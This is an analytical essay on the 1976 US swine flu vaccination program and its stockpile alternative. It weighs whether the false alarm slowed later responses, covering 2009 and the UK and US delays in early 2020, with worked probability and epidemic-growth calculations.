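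Reuel Stallones went further and told the committee that it had no choice. Sencer later recalled Stallones's reasons: a new strain was passing between people, a pandemic had followed every earlier new strain, and for the first time there was enough knowledge and time to vaccinate everyone.

The record of earlier strains was weaker evidence than it seemed. It covered only two or three pandemics, and researchers had studied those strains because they caused pandemics. A strain that infected a few hundred people and then died out might have gone unnoticed. Laboratories had not isolated swine flu from a person until 1974. Sencer and Millar describe two human infections in 1974 and 1975, neither of which spread beyond family members who had contact with pigs. Nobody knew how many outbreaks like the one at Fort Dix had died out before, or therefore how often such an outbreak led to a pandemic.

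Besides treating a false alarm as having no downside, Stallones's four-cell table compared only two options, a program and no program, and left out a third, the stockpile.

| | Pandemic | No pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate everyone in advance | Most people have protection before the virus arrives | Cost of the vaccine and the injections, side effects, lost trust |
| Make the vaccine and hold it | Protection comes later, and too late for some | Cost of the vaccine |
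| Do nothing | Almost nobody has protection | No cost |

Sencer and Millar's defense works well as an argument for the first row over the third. Alexander and the other critics wanted the second.

### Deciding more than necessary

Neustadt and Fineberg's main criticism is that only the manufacturing decision was urgent. Even the original schedule did not have injections starting until July. Ford could have ordered the vaccine in March, paid the states to plan, and decided about injections in early summer without delaying any of them. This criticism is hard to answer because it holds whether the chance of a pandemic was 2% or 20%.

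Officials had bureaucratic reasons for deciding everything at once. *Reflections* describes the tactical advantage for Sencer, who could use the manufacturers' deadline to win approval for the whole program. James Cavanaugh, a White House aide who handled health matters, asked HEW about ordering the vaccine first and choosing how to distribute it later. HEW told him that the virus would spread too fast for that. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, saw no reason to make a busy president decide twice. He also thought that holding back might make Ford look indecisive, or willing to trade lives for money. Another participant told Neustadt and Fineberg that Sencer's memorandum was "a gun to our head", because someone would leak it if Ford refused.

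In a later interview with WNYC Studios, Fineberg compared making the vaccine to buying insurance. A stockpile would have been fairly expensive insurance, because $100 million of the $135 million that Congress appropriated was for the vaccine itself. Leaving the vaccine unused would have saved at most $35 million, so most of the advantage of stockpiling had to come from avoiding side effects, lawsuits and damage to the CDC's reputation. The damage to its reputation was foreseeable. One of the staff members who met with Sencer on March 9 recalled that they expected accusations of "crying wolf" if no pandemic came. Neustadt and Fineberg found no sign that Sencer or anyone above him weighed this risk.

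A stockpile also needs a rule for when to use it, and this was the point of Alexander's question, which *Reflections* shortens to "Which evidence would make us alter course to what?" Alexander asked because he thought doctors should be conservative about putting foreign material into people's bodies, especially on the scale of 200 million people. He also expected the public to cooperate far better once flu was visibly spreading. If it reached Denver, he said, everybody would move fast to vaccinate Seattle.

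Alexander raised the matter so mildly that other members only vaguely remembered something about stockpiling. Harold Schmeck, who was covering the meeting for the *New York Times*, remembered him asking how far the preparations and the disease would each have to progress before the government stopped and stored the vaccine. Sencer, who chaired the meeting, did not ask him to elaborate. He and his staff had dismissed stockpiling the day before. At some point, one of two senior health officials warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

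Ford had no basis for reconsidering in the summer because nobody had answered the question. Cooper kept telling him that a pandemic was possible and that its probability was unknown, both of which would still have been true after a year without a case.

The evidence had in fact changed. By April 7, Dowdle writes, investigators had found no further transmission of the virus anywhere in the world. At Fort Dix, it had failed to displace the ordinary A/Victoria strain, and the outbreak was beginning to look like an isolated event. A rough calculation shows how much a quiet summer should have mattered. Suppose that the chance of a pandemic was 10% in the spring, and that a virus about to cause one had an even chance of being detected somewhere by the end of September. If nobody detected it, the chance falls to

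(0.10 × 0.5) ÷ (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) = 5.3%.

That is just below the 6% chance at which the adult program could break even if every adult accepted the vaccine. If surveillance would have caught such a virus four times out of five, the chance falls to 2.2%.

Sencer and Millar point out that in 1918 the first outbreak, at Fort Riley in April, was not followed by widespread outbreaks until late summer. This was a good reason not to relax in June 1976. By October 1, when vaccination began, late summer had passed without a second outbreak. The Harvard Crimson's *Flu Flop*, published the following January, described an epidemic as having gone from unlikely to nearly impossible. That is too strong, given how little surveillance there was in poorer countries, but an epidemic had become less likely.

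The General Accounting Office recommended in 1977 that HEW set fixed points for formally reevaluating any program based on very limited scientific data. Sencer replied that officials had in effect held such reviews in June, July and December. Neustadt and Fineberg think review dates are of little use without a public list of the assumptions behind the original decision. The 1976 plan assumed, among other things, that one dose per person would be enough and that no liability legislation would be needed. Both assumptions were in serious doubt by the end of June. With such a list, officials would have had to ask whether the March decision still made sense.

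Their other recommendations follow from the same diagnosis. They want the HEW Secretary to make expert panels answer each of a set of specific questions, because doctors tend to avoid details that cause disagreement. Scientists from outside the flu field should check the panel's logic, since specialists who have known one another for years tend to agree. Experienced state and city administrators should advise on what could go wrong in practice. One senior health official told them that officials could have foreseen many of the program's problems by spending a day brainstorming Murphy's Law.

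Neustadt and Fineberg would also limit federal flu vaccination to people at real risk of death, unless a new strain had already proved to be a killer like the 1918 virus. They openly accept that this meant waiting to vaccinate everyone else until people somewhere in the world had died of the strain, because researchers had no way to predict how deadly it would be.

### Could a stockpile have outrun the virus?

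CDC staff rejected the stockpile because of what they called "jet spread". A vaccinated person needed about two weeks to develop immunity, while an infected person fell ill within a few days. In those two weeks flu could spread through a city, and air travelers could carry it across the country. Organizing clinics, doctors and volunteers would also take time. The staff concluded that everyone had to be immune before the virus arrived.

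The objection is about lead time, and how serious it is depends on how fast the virus spreads and how fast people can be vaccinated. Vice President Nelson Rockefeller saw in March that speed mattered and suggested asking a military logistics officer how to vaccinate the country in two to four weeks, but nobody followed up. Under the trigger that Neustadt and Fineberg propose, the push to vaccinate would start at a second outbreak. Leading skeptics told them that vaccination could then have been planned and completed within two months.

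That claim is optimistic. Vaccinating 150 million people in 60 days would take more than 17 million injections a week, and the actual program gave 6.4 million in its best week. But clinics reached that rate when there was no visible threat and many doctors had doubts. The Legionnaires' deaths also led Congress to pass the liability bill in about a week, even though swine flu had not caused them. The stockpile would have needed that law in advance.

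The other speed is how fast the virus spread, which nobody measured in 1976. Lessler, Cummings and colleagues (2007), in *Transmissibility of Swine Flu at Fort Dix, 1976*, reconstructed the outbreak with mathematical models and simulations. They estimated that it involved 230 cases and at least six successive person-to-person transmissions, and that each case infected an average of 1.2 others (plausible range 1.1 to 1.4). The estimated serial interval, the average time between a case and the next one it causes, was 1.9 days (plausible range 1.6 to 3.8).

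These figures give an approximate doubling time:

doubling time = serial interval × ln 2 ÷ ln R,

where R is the reproduction number. For the central estimates this is 1.9 × 0.693 ÷ 0.182, or about 7 days.

The table below covers the period from when 1,000 Americans have the virus to when a tenth of the population, about 21 million people, have caught it. It assumes that growth continues at a steady rate, injections begin at once and proceed evenly, and each person becomes immune 14 days after injection. The last row illustrates a faster-spreading virus, with an R of 2 and a serial interval of 4 days.

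| Virus | Doubling time | Time to 21 million infections | Share of a 60-day rollout immune by then | People immune by then at the best 1976 pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Dix, slowest (R 1.1, 3.8 days) | 28 days | 13 months | All | Everyone |
| Fort Dix, central (R 1.2, 1.9 days) | 7 days | 104 days | All | 82 million |
| Fort Dix, fastest (R 1.4, 1.6 days) | 3.3 days | 47 days | 56% | 31 million |
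| Faster virus (R 2, 4 days) | 4 days | 58 days | 73% | 40 million |

If the virus had spread at the rate of the central Fort Dix estimate, the skeptics' two-month rollout would have been fast enough, with time to spare. The real virus would probably have spread even more slowly, because recruits in crowded barracks pass on infections more easily than civilians do. The pseudonymous public health blogger revere (2009) explains that stress, close contact and a lack of immunity let a weak virus spread at Fort Dix when it could not spread outside. With an R of 1.2, an epidemic stops growing once 17% of people are immune, or about 36 million Americans. At its best pace, the 1976 program could have vaccinated that many in under six weeks, and many people over 50 already had antibodies. *Estimates of the reproduction number for seasonal, pandemic, and zoonotic influenza* reviews published estimates,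 including six for flu viruses that had crossed from animals to humans. Four of the six were below 1, and the Fort Dix figure was the highest.

Testing the stockpile only against this virus would be a mistake, though. Officials in 1976 did not know its R, and a second outbreak big enough to set off the trigger would have suggested a virus that spread well among civilians. White and Pagano (2008), in *Transmissibility of the Influenza Virus in the 1918 Pandemic*, estimated an R between 1.34 and 3.21 for several Maryland communities, so the R in the table's last row is well within the range for the 1918 virus. Against a virus like that, when a tenth of the population had fallen ill, even a two-month rollout would leave more than a quarter of the people it was meant to protect without immunity, and a rollout at the 1976 pace would leave most Americans vulnerable.

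Detecting an outbreak would use up some of the remaining time. At Fort Dix, the virus had been circulating since about January 5, but the CDC's laboratory did not identify it until February 12, when the outbreak was almost over. A similar five-week delay would leave only 23 days in the last row, and only people vaccinated in the first nine days would be immune in time. Laboratories already looking for swine flu would presumably have found a second outbreak faster. A trigger that counted outbreaks abroad might also have gained time, since the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 caused epidemics in Asia before they reached the United States.

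So the reply about jet spread was reasonable for a fast virus, and vaccinating in advance had real value. Advance vaccination beats a stockpile on average if

chance of a pandemic × share of the benefit lost by waiting × total benefit > extra cost of injecting now.

With a benefit of $6 billion and an extra cost of $35 million, a 10% chance of a pandemic justifies vaccinating in advance if waiting would lose more than about 6% of the benefit. At a 2% chance, waiting would have to lose more than about 29%. The calculation leaves out side effects and public trust, both of which favor stockpiling the vaccine. It also assumes that the vaccine could have prevented the whole loss, which favors vaccinating in advance.

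An official who still believed the 10% estimate on October 1 could therefore defend starting injections, but this would have been much harder for one who had lowered that estimate after a summer without cases. The March decision has no similar defense, because officials would have lost nothing by waiting to decide on injections until the vaccine was ready.

### The World Health Organization's advice to wait

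Two weeks after Ford's announcement, the World Health Organization (WHO) looked at nearly the same evidence and made a much more cautious recommendation. Experts from more than a dozen countries met in Geneva on April 7 and 8. Their report listed three options for countries able to produce a swine flu vaccine, in this order: storing it in bulk, adding the new strain to the ordinary flu vaccine, and using the swine flu vaccine separately. Governments would watch the international surveillance network for signs of spread.

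This resembles Alexander's proposal, but Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, used drafts, letters and interviews to show that the reasons for it were largely practical. Hardly any country except the United States could make enough vaccine for its population. Evans Medical, which produced virtually all of Britain's flu vaccine, made just over a million doses a year and might have reached three million by running its factory around the clock. Donald Henderson, who led the WHO's smallpox eradication campaign, chaired a meeting with European manufacturers and judged that the spare capacity was "zilch". He wrote to Neustadt in 1979 that the committee's decision might look sound and rational in retrospect, but he knew it was "borne of necessity".

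The experts also worried that governments might instead use vaccines made from live, weakened viruses, which were cheaper and easier to produce and which the Soviet Union had used for years. A live vaccine virus could spread to other people and regain its strength, or exchange genes with another flu strain. The report urged extreme caution about using the swine virus in a live vaccine. This concern was justified, because in 1977, according to Dowdle, a flu virus identical to a laboratory strain from 1950–51 spread around the world, probably through human negligence.

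Dehner finds that successive drafts made the threat sound milder. Bulk storage moved from third place to first, and a summary of the opening speech dropped a reference to person-to-person spread. The report also highlighted a British experiment on six volunteers, in which one became moderately ill, two became mildly ill and three showed no noticeable illness. The virus had been passed through hens' eggs six times, which tends to weaken it, so the result was little evidence of how it would behave in the general population.

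Dowdle, who helped draft the conclusions, gave Dehner a different account of the meeting. He said that he fully agreed with the outcome and that the lack of new cases had influenced him. He thought even poor surveillance should have picked up something by April. The two accounts are compatible, since the experts had a good scientific reason to be less worried than the Americans had been in March, and most of their governments could have done little even if they had been more worried.

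The absence of a pandemic does not prove that the WHO was right or that Ford was wrong. Dehner argues that if the virus had spread, the WHO's advice would have repeated the failures of 1957 and 1968, when the epidemics peaked less than six months after discovery and vaccine arrived too late. Countries with stored vaccine would have struggled to distribute it in time, and those that waited for more cases before starting production would have had no chance of doing so.

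## Did the false alarm make later officials slower to act?

The calculations so far don't count lost public trust. Some people think this is the greatest harm from a false alarm, because the public may ignore the next warning and officials may hesitate to give one. In *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg predicted that critics would almost certainly accuse the CDC of crying wolf when it next proposed something new in preventive medicine. They thought the damage would last for some years, but not forever.

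Such a cost could be large enough to change the decision. Suppose that a false alarm now would destroy a share s of the benefit of responding to the next real threat, and that the chance of such a threat arriving while people still remember the false alarm is q. If a full response to the next threat would also prevent harm B, acting now is worthwhile on average when

p × B > C + (1 − p) × q × s × B.

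Flu pandemics have occurred about three times a century, which makes q about one in four over ten years. The chance of a pandemic would have to exceed the figures below even if the measure itself cost nothing.

| Share of the next response lost (s) | Chance of a pandemic needed to justify acting |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 11% |

The advisory committee's private estimates of the chance of a pandemic in March 1976 mostly ranged from 2% to 20%. If a false alarm weakens the next response by a tenth, acting is justified across nearly all of that range. If it weakens the response by half, much of the range is too low to justify acting. The size of this weakening, s, is hard to measure directly, but the years after 1976 give some idea of it.

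### Blame and dismissals

Sencer and Millar recall that four days after the program stopped, the *New York Times* published an opinion article titled "Swine Flu Fiasco", which blamed political expediency and the self-interest of health officials. Many people also believed that the program had cost $1.9 billion, because newspapers had confused its cost with that of the much larger spending bill that contained its funding. Dehner finds that the public remembered the word "fiasco".

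Sencer lost his job, but only partly because of swine flu. *Califano Comes In*, another chapter of Neustadt and Fineberg's study, explains that the new administration decided in late January 1977 to replace him, after consulting outsiders. It concluded, on balance, that he had run the CDC for too long, more than ten years, and that swine flu had made him less effective. On February 4 Califano's deputy, Hale Champion, told Sencer privately that he would be replaced in due course.

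Three days later, Sencer was presenting evidence at a public meeting on flu vaccine when a wire service reported that he was leaving. Califano took him aside, and reporters who saw them talking assumed that Califano had just fired him to distance himself from the swine flu program. A leading epidemiologist told Neustadt and Fineberg that Sencer "was canned for doing his job". Cooper was also removed, partly because of what he symbolized, although new administrations often replace people in such posts.

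Observers could have concluded that a bold response to a threat that never arrives can end a career, but whether later officials acted on that lesson is a separate question. Sencer did not, since he still defended overreaction as the safer error thirty years later.

### Flu vaccination after 1976

Federal policy became more cautious at first. In March 1977 Califano accepted advice to leave the following winter's vaccine to private manufacturers and to recommend it only for people at high risk, which had been the government's policy in 1975.

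A harder test came that December, when the Soviet Union reported that a new strain, soon known as Russian flu, was causing epidemics among children and young adults. Hinman (1979), who headed the CDC's immunization division, described the response in *Influenza Immunization Program*. In March 1978 the administration asked Congress for $15 million to provide 8 to 9 million doses to people at high risk. A House committee blocked the funding in July, but Congress approved $8.2 million in late August. By the end of January 1979, the program had given fewer than a million doses.

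The low numbers look like the effect Neustadt and Fineberg predicted, but the state and local health departments running the program mostly gave practical reasons for them. Of 48 departments surveyed, 43 blamed late funding, and 28 said flu shots had to compete with a campaign to vaccinate children. Congress might have been slow because it remembered 1976, but Hinman does not say so.

Liability is a better-documented link. Seventeen departments named it as a problem, and Neustadt and Fineberg had suspected that the government was keeping the program small partly to avoid alarming manufacturers and insurers. Congress could fix this aftereffect of 1976 with a law, but it could not restore trust that way.

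The federal government was also doing more about flu than before 1976, when it had no national program to support flu vaccination. In January 1978 a public conference convened by Califano recommended a long-term federal commitment to vaccinating high-risk people every year.

Vaccination rates show no collapse either. CDC's *Influenza and Pneumococcal Vaccination Coverage Levels* gives the share of Americans aged 65 and over who received a flu shot.

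| Period | Share vaccinated |
|---|---|
| 1973–1985, except 1976–77 | 22% to 30% |
| 1976–77 | 38% |
| 1989 | 33% |
| 1993 | 52% |

The last two figures come from a different survey, so small differences between them and the earlier ones mean little. But the rate returned to its earlier level, and it should have fallen below that level if the swine flu program had badly damaged confidence in flu vaccine. Still, the rate might have risen sooner without the program, and older people whose doctors recommend an annual shot are a poor guide to how the whole country would react to an emergency vaccine.

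Historians have nonetheless described a lasting backlash against mass vaccination, as UPI (2009) reported when a new swine flu appeared. Other events could explain much of the distrust. In Discover's *Why Americans Fear They're Playing Vaccine Roulette*, the pediatrician Paul Offit traces the modern anti-vaccine movement to a 1982 television documentary that blamed the whooping cough vaccine for brain damage. The documentary led to congressional hearings and new campaign groups across the country.

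### The 2009 pandemic

The United States was much better prepared for the swine flu pandemic of 2009 than it had been for swine flu in 1976. This suggests that the false alarm had not made officials afraid to prepare, since such fear should have shown most clearly when swine flu returned. According to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, health agencies before 1976 mostly started planning only after someone had detected a new virus. In 2005, prompted largely by bird flu, President George W. Bush announced a $7 billion strategy that covered vaccines, antiviral drugs and emergency planning. A law passed soon afterwards let the government protect manufacturers from lawsuits in an emergency, so they would not have to wait for Congress as they had in 1976.

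Tevi Troy, who worked on these preparations as a senior health official, reviewed the results in *Heading Off the Next Pandemic*, published in The New Atlantis. When a new H1N1 flu virus broke out in Mexico in spring 2009, the Obama administration used the Bush plan and a stockpile of 50 million courses of antiviral drugs. Unlike the Fort Dix virus, this one was clearly spreading from person to person in the general population. Fineberg said in *Swine flu of 1976* that policymakers had learned to separate developing a vaccine from deciding who should get it.

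Commentators often mentioned 1976. Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* reminded readers in June 2009 that Sencer had lost his job and that the government had eventually paid more than $90 million to people who said the vaccine had harmed them. In Relias Media's *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response*, the physician William Schaffner described a "lingering concern" about Guillain-Barré syndrome. Officials still ordered vaccine for a large part of the population and offered it to the public, though memories of 1976 may have made some people reluctant to take it.

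The American program lost credibility for a different reason. In July 2009 the government projected that 160 million doses would be available by the fall. By September officials knew that they would miss their targets, but they waited until October to cut one estimate from 40 million doses to 28 million, and by then clinics were already turning people away. People complained about the shortage. Much of the vaccine then arrived too late to be useful, the government threw away millions of doses, and people complained that there had been too much.

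The pandemic was also milder than many had feared. The New Atlantis gives about 18,500 deaths worldwide, compared with about a million in 1968. The first figure counts only laboratory-confirmed deaths, and later estimates were many times higher. Even so, most people who caught the virus recovered without serious illness.

Some European countries had more trouble. *Vaccine hesitancy among general practitioners in Southern France* describes disputes in France over the cost of the campaign, its alarming messages and advisers' conflicts of interest. Only 8% of the French population was vaccinated. General practitioners resented being left out because the government wanted people to go to special vaccination centers. France had also been arguing about the safety of the hepatitis B vaccine since the 1990s, so the false alarm was not the only source of distrust.

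*Quality of life and trust among young people with narcolepsy* reports that about 350 children and adolescents in Sweden developed narcolepsy, a chronic sleep disorder, after receiving Pandemrix, the vaccine used there. Their families had followed official advice. As with Guillain-Barré syndrome in 1976, a rare side effect became much harder to defend once the flu turned out to be mild.

Critics then accused the WHO of exaggerating the threat. The journalist Michael Fumento called the pandemic a hoax and argued that the WHO had used it to save face after predicting a bird flu pandemic that never came. In 2010 a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe criticized the WHO's secrecy and its advisers' links with drug companies. Part of the dispute was about the word "pandemic". The WHO used it because the virus had spread widely, whatever its severity, but many people associated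 it with the 1918 flu.

The WHO replied that the pandemic was real and that commercial interests had not influenced its decisions. It also asked an independent committee, chaired by Fineberg, to review its response. The committee reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of misconduct, but it criticized the WHO for keeping its emergency advisers' names secret during the pandemic and for describing pandemics inconsistently. Its broader conclusion, that the world was poorly prepared for a severe pandemic, did not support doing less next time.

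Troy rejected Fumento's charge, arguing that health officials have no reason to exaggerate because they know people will stop listening if they cry wolf too often. His defense suggests that the fear of a false alarm influences officials. Fumento's theory implies that a false alarm instead tempts officials to exaggerate the next threat to prove they were right all along. The same embarrassment could make some officials more reluctant to raise an alarm and others more likely to exaggerate.

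### Memories of swine flu in early 2020

A false alarm could have delayed the response to COVID-19 in two ways. Health officials might have recognized the danger but kept quiet to protect their reputations, or political leaders might have dismissed the warnings because earlier ones had been false alarms.

There is some evidence that the memory of the 2009 swine flu pandemic led Boris Johnson, the British prime minister at the time, to expect COVID-19 to be mild. Dominic Cummings, his former chief adviser, told a parliamentary committee in May 2021 that Johnson had regarded COVID-19 as a scare story in February 2020 and had called it the new swine flu. This is one man's recollection, and Cummings had fallen out with Johnson by then. Even if it is accurate, it does not show that Johnson feared being blamed for overreacting, or that he would have locked down earlier without the memory of 2009.

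The link to 1976 is more speculative. People have suggested that American health officials were slow in 2020 because they remembered what happened to the CDC after swine flu, but usually only as a possible factor. Stronger evidence would be a memo or testimony in which an official gave 1976 as a reason to wait.

Early in the pandemic, Fineberg discussed the lessons of 1976 in ProPublica's *Our goal should be to crush the curve*. He talked about the shortage of tests, poor communication between experts and politicians, and the "false choice" between saving lives and saving the economy. He did not say that anyone was holding back for fear of another 1976. Nobody asked him about this directly, so his silence is only weak evidence that the false alarm didn't slow officials down.

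There is good evidence that false alarms bring blame, but poor evidence that they slow the next response. A large value of s is hard to reconcile with steady vaccination rates after 1976 and with how much governments prepared before 2009. Concern for their reputations might still have made individual officials more timid in ways these records would not show.

### Fineberg's later view of 1976

Fineberg still thinks that Sencer and his superiors gave too little weight to the CDC's reputation. In his interview with WNYC Studios, he listed this among five things they could have done better. But he also said public health officials should give great weight to protecting the public, even at some risk to their future credibility. In 2009 he had compared people who dismiss warnings of unlikely disasters to homeowners who skip a year of insurance. Most of those homeowners save money, but he still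 thought skipping it was foolhardy.

The experience of 1976 did not make him cautious about COVID-19. He told ProPublica that anyone comparing the present to the past should first ask how they differ, and the obvious difference was that this pandemic was already happening. He wanted a single commander with the president's full authority, a mask for everyone in public, and hotels used for quarantine, to defeat the virus in ten weeks. He warned that half-measures would leave people sick and afraid and keep the economy from recovering. He also said that if swine flu had spread in the fall of 1976, the book on it would have been about the failure to vaccinate enough people.

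## Why did governments wait in early 2020?

In early 2020, health services detected the epidemic weeks late, ran too few tests to measure its growth, and followed plans written for a different disease. These causes of the delay are better documented than fear of another swine flu fiasco, which explains little of it. The evidence is fullest for the United Kingdom, where the Covid-19 Inquiry's report of November 2025 drew on 166 witnesses and 180,000 relevant documents, according to Paul's *UK Covid inquiry*.

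### From the first warnings to lockdown

Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer for England, told the Inquiry that he first became seriously concerned on January 16. By then it was clear that the virus was new and fairly clear that it passed between people. openDemocracy reports that his superior, Chris Whitty, did not think there was enough evidence to act. On January 22 Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, convened the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) for its first meeting on the virus. The WHO declared an international emergency on January 30, and the UK announced its first cases the next day.

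The Inquiry concluded that by this point ministers should have recognized a "serious and immediate threat" and begun urgent planning, according to BBC News. Scientists knew that China had far more serious cases than it was reporting and that the virus had left the country. The UK's four governments also knew that, in a reasonable worst case, up to 80% of the population would catch it.

Little changed in the following weeks. In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, the Inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, called February 2020 "a lost month". Prime Minister Boris Johnson spent part of it at a country house. openDemocracy's *Boris Johnson took no Covid updates during February 2020 half-term break* reports that his staff sent him no information about the virus between February 14 and 24. It mentions two meetings of COBR, the government's emergency committee, in those ten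 days, but The Doctor, the magazine of the British Medical Association, reports that neither COBR nor the Cabinet met during the school holiday. By both accounts, Johnson was uninvolved while Italy was sealing off eleven northern towns. He first chaired COBR on March 2.

The government's plan, published on March 3, was to contain the virus by tracing and isolating each case, and to slow its spread if that failed. The Inquiry found that containment had failed by March 12, but scientists had not advised giving it up because they did not know how widely the virus was spreading. Whitty did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon containment and preferred to wait until the WHO accepted that there was a pandemic, which it did on March 11. The Inquiry called this the wrong approach.

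On March 12 the British government asked people with a new cough or a fever to stay at home for seven days, and it stopped testing people with mild symptoms outside hospitals. The next day SAGE recognized that there were many more cases in the country than it had thought. On March 16 the government advised everyone to avoid unnecessary contact. The same day, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson and his colleagues at Imperial College London projected 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything to slow the virus. The government closed schools and pubs on March 20 and announced the lockdown on March 23.

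Hallett accepts that politicians worked under extreme pressure and at first without good data, but she criticizes them for not using February to prepare. None of the four governments had planned for a lockdown. *Covid Inquiry* (Dunton, 2025) reports the finding that a lockdown was already unavoidable when ministers first considered one.

A rough calculation supports this part of the criticism without relying on hindsight. The full report, Hallett's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025), gives an overall fatality ratio for COVID-19 of between 0.5% and 1%, and British scientists were using similar figures early in 2020. If 80% of 67 million people caught the virus, about 270,000 to 540,000 would die. Suppose an official in early February gave this worst case only a 5% chance and expected preparation to prevent a tenth of the deaths. Preparation would still save 1,300 to 2,700 lives on average. That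 could have justified expanding laboratories, hiring contact tracers and drafting rules for a lockdown, but not a lockdown in February, which would have cost far more.

### An epidemic seen weeks late

Hospitals were a poor early warning system because patients took so long to become critically ill. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch estimated the delay between infection and intensive care at about three weeks. With a doubling time of 3 days, infections grow 128-fold in that time. A country admitting 5 patients a day to intensive care would therefore be admitting 640 a day three weeks later, even if it stopped all transmission immediately.

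In Wuhan, the number of critically ill patients peaked three and a half to four weeks after the city imposed controls, Lipsitch explained in Harvard Gazette's *Public urged to ramp up social distancing, increase coronavirus tests* (2020). At the peak, Wuhan had about 2.8 critical cases for every 10,000 adults, roughly equal to the number of intensive care beds per 10,000 adults in the United States. Guangzhou imposed controls earlier in its epidemic, and its peak was a hundredth as high.

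Britain could have found infections sooner if it had tested more people. For most of February, doctors mainly tested people who had come from affected countries or had been in contact with a known case. In *Establishment and lineage dynamics of the SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in the UK* (2021), du Plessis, McCrone and colleagues used virus genomes to identify more than 1,000 chains of transmission that began with introductions into the country. Many travelers had brought the virus from Spain and France, while officials were watching mainly for cases from China and, later, Italy.

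The official figures were also hard to interpret. The health department had confirmed 273 cases by March 8 and 1,372 by March 15, a fivefold rise that implies a doubling time of 3 days. But the number of people tested had also risen, from about 23,500 to 40,300, so some of the growth in confirmed cases might have come from more testing.

On March 13, SAGE concluded that Britain was further along the epidemic curve than it had believed, but on broadly the same trajectory. On March 16 it still thought cases were doubling every five or six days, so it had corrected its estimate of the number of cases but not yet its estimate of how fast they were growing. To see how much each correction matters, suppose hospitals will fill when infections reach 32 times the number officials believe there are.

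| True number of infections | Doubling time | Time until hospitals fill |
|---|---|---|
| As officials believe | 5 days | 25 days |
| Four times higher | 5 days | 15 days |
| Four times higher | 3 days | 9 days |

A government with 25 days left can reasonably introduce one measure, watch its effect and then consider another, but 9 days is too short for this because the first measure's effect would only just be starting to show. Pellis and colleagues' estimate of the doubling time puts the UK close to the last row.

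Vallance told the Inquiry that SAGE had called for urgent and strict action from March 16 and that the government then waited another week. A 2023 post on the blog julesandjames disputes this. The post found no documentary evidence that SAGE had made such a call, and argues that the change in the estimated doubling time made the problem so much more urgent. Johnson's adviser Dominic Cummings went further and accused the Inquiry of covering up how wrong the scientists had been. Cummings has his own reputation to defend, since the Inquiry criticized him severely.

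SAGE's advice on March 13 gives the critics some support. SAGE recommended household isolation and the distancing of vulnerable people "soon", and scheduled its review of wider measures for March 17. Hallett nonetheless concluded that by mid-March governments had received clear and compelling advice that uncontrolled growth would cause unacceptable loss of life. Ministers may have delayed acting on that advice, which the scientists had been slow to provide.

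### Testing in the United States and South Korea

South Korea announced its first case on January 20, and the United States announced its first a day later. In *How Korea trounced U.S. in race to test people for coronavirus* (2020), Terhune, Levine and colleagues at Reuters report that on January 27, when South Korea had only four known cases, its health officials called representatives of more than 20 medical companies to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station. The officials asked for a test and promised to approve it quickly. They approved the first one a week later, and by the end of February the country was testing thousands of people a day, some of them in their cars.

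American officials relied on a single test made by the CDC, the agency that had run the swine flu program. The CDC began sending kits to state laboratories in the first week of February. Within days, many laboratories found that the kits gave positive results on samples containing no virus. The CDC later traced the fault to contamination and a design flaw in one component. Until the end of the month, most states had to send samples to the CDC in Atlanta. Hospitals and private laboratories could not easily use their own tests instead, because they first needed emergency authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA relaxed that rule on February 29.

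With so few tests, the CDC reserved them mostly for people who had traveled to China or met a known patient, which made local spread almost impossible to detect. On February 26 the CDC announced the first American case with no known source, a woman in northern California. Her doctors had waited days for a test because she did not meet the criteria. In April, officials in Santa Clara County, California, announced that a resident who had died at home on February 6 had been infected.

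| | South Korea | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case announced | January 20 | January 31 | January 21 |
| Tests by mid-March (approximate) | 290,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Residents per test | 180 | 1,700 | 5,500 |

Some of these figures count tests and others count people tested, but the differences are too large for that to matter much. At a Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health press conference on March 11, Marc Lipsitch said that every place in the country either knew it had many cases or had not looked for them (*Coronavirus (COVID-19) press conference with Marc Lipsitch*, 2020). He recommended assuming the virus was already in the places that had not looked. The White House issued national distancing guidelines on March 16, the same day as the British advice.

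South Korea brought a large outbreak under control without a national lockdown, partly by tracing contacts aggressively. A cluster at a church in the city of Daegu caused the outbreak in late February, and the country confirmed 909 new cases on its worst day. By mid-March daily cases had fallen below 100. The government traced contacts using phone and credit card records, in ways that many Americans and Europeans would have resisted. It had gained the power to use these records after an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which is caused by another coronavirus, killed 38 people there in 2015.

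### Plans built for influenza

Britain had also prepared for a pandemic, but mainly one of influenza. Its other plans were for much smaller outbreaks of highly dangerous diseases, and COVID-19 fitted neither kind of plan. Hallett criticizes an attitude she summarizes as "ready for flu, ready for anything".

The two diseases called for different measures. A person who catches flu typically infects others within two or three days, and many infected people have no symptoms. Contact tracers can rarely keep up, so flu planners reasonably expected to slow a pandemic but not stop it. COVID-19 took longer to spread from one person to the next, about five days on average. People could spread it before feeling ill, which made tracing difficult, but South Korea showed that a large and fast tracing system could still help. Britain had no such system, which the Inquiry blames on flawed pandemic planning.

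Having a plan also gave people false confidence. In the 2019 Global Health Security Index, an international ranking of preparedness, the United States came first and the United Kingdom second, well ahead of South Korea in ninth. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, repeatedly assured the Cabinet that Britain was ready. *Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025) reports the finding that Hancock gave other departments a false impression of how well his own was coping. Chris Wormald, the most senior official in Hancock's department, failed to correct him. Johnson and his staff might have taken charge earlier if they had known how much trouble the department was in.

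*Decision making in a crisis*, an analysis of Britain's first responses, adds that the government had no long-term strategy and that it was unclear who was responsible for what. The Treasury's economic support, by contrast, had clear objectives, according to the report. Ministers also had not told SAGE what they were trying to achieve. Scientists can estimate how many deaths a measure would prevent, but they can't recommend one without knowing whether the goal is to stop the virus or to keep hospitals from overflowing.

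### Fatigue and a second peak

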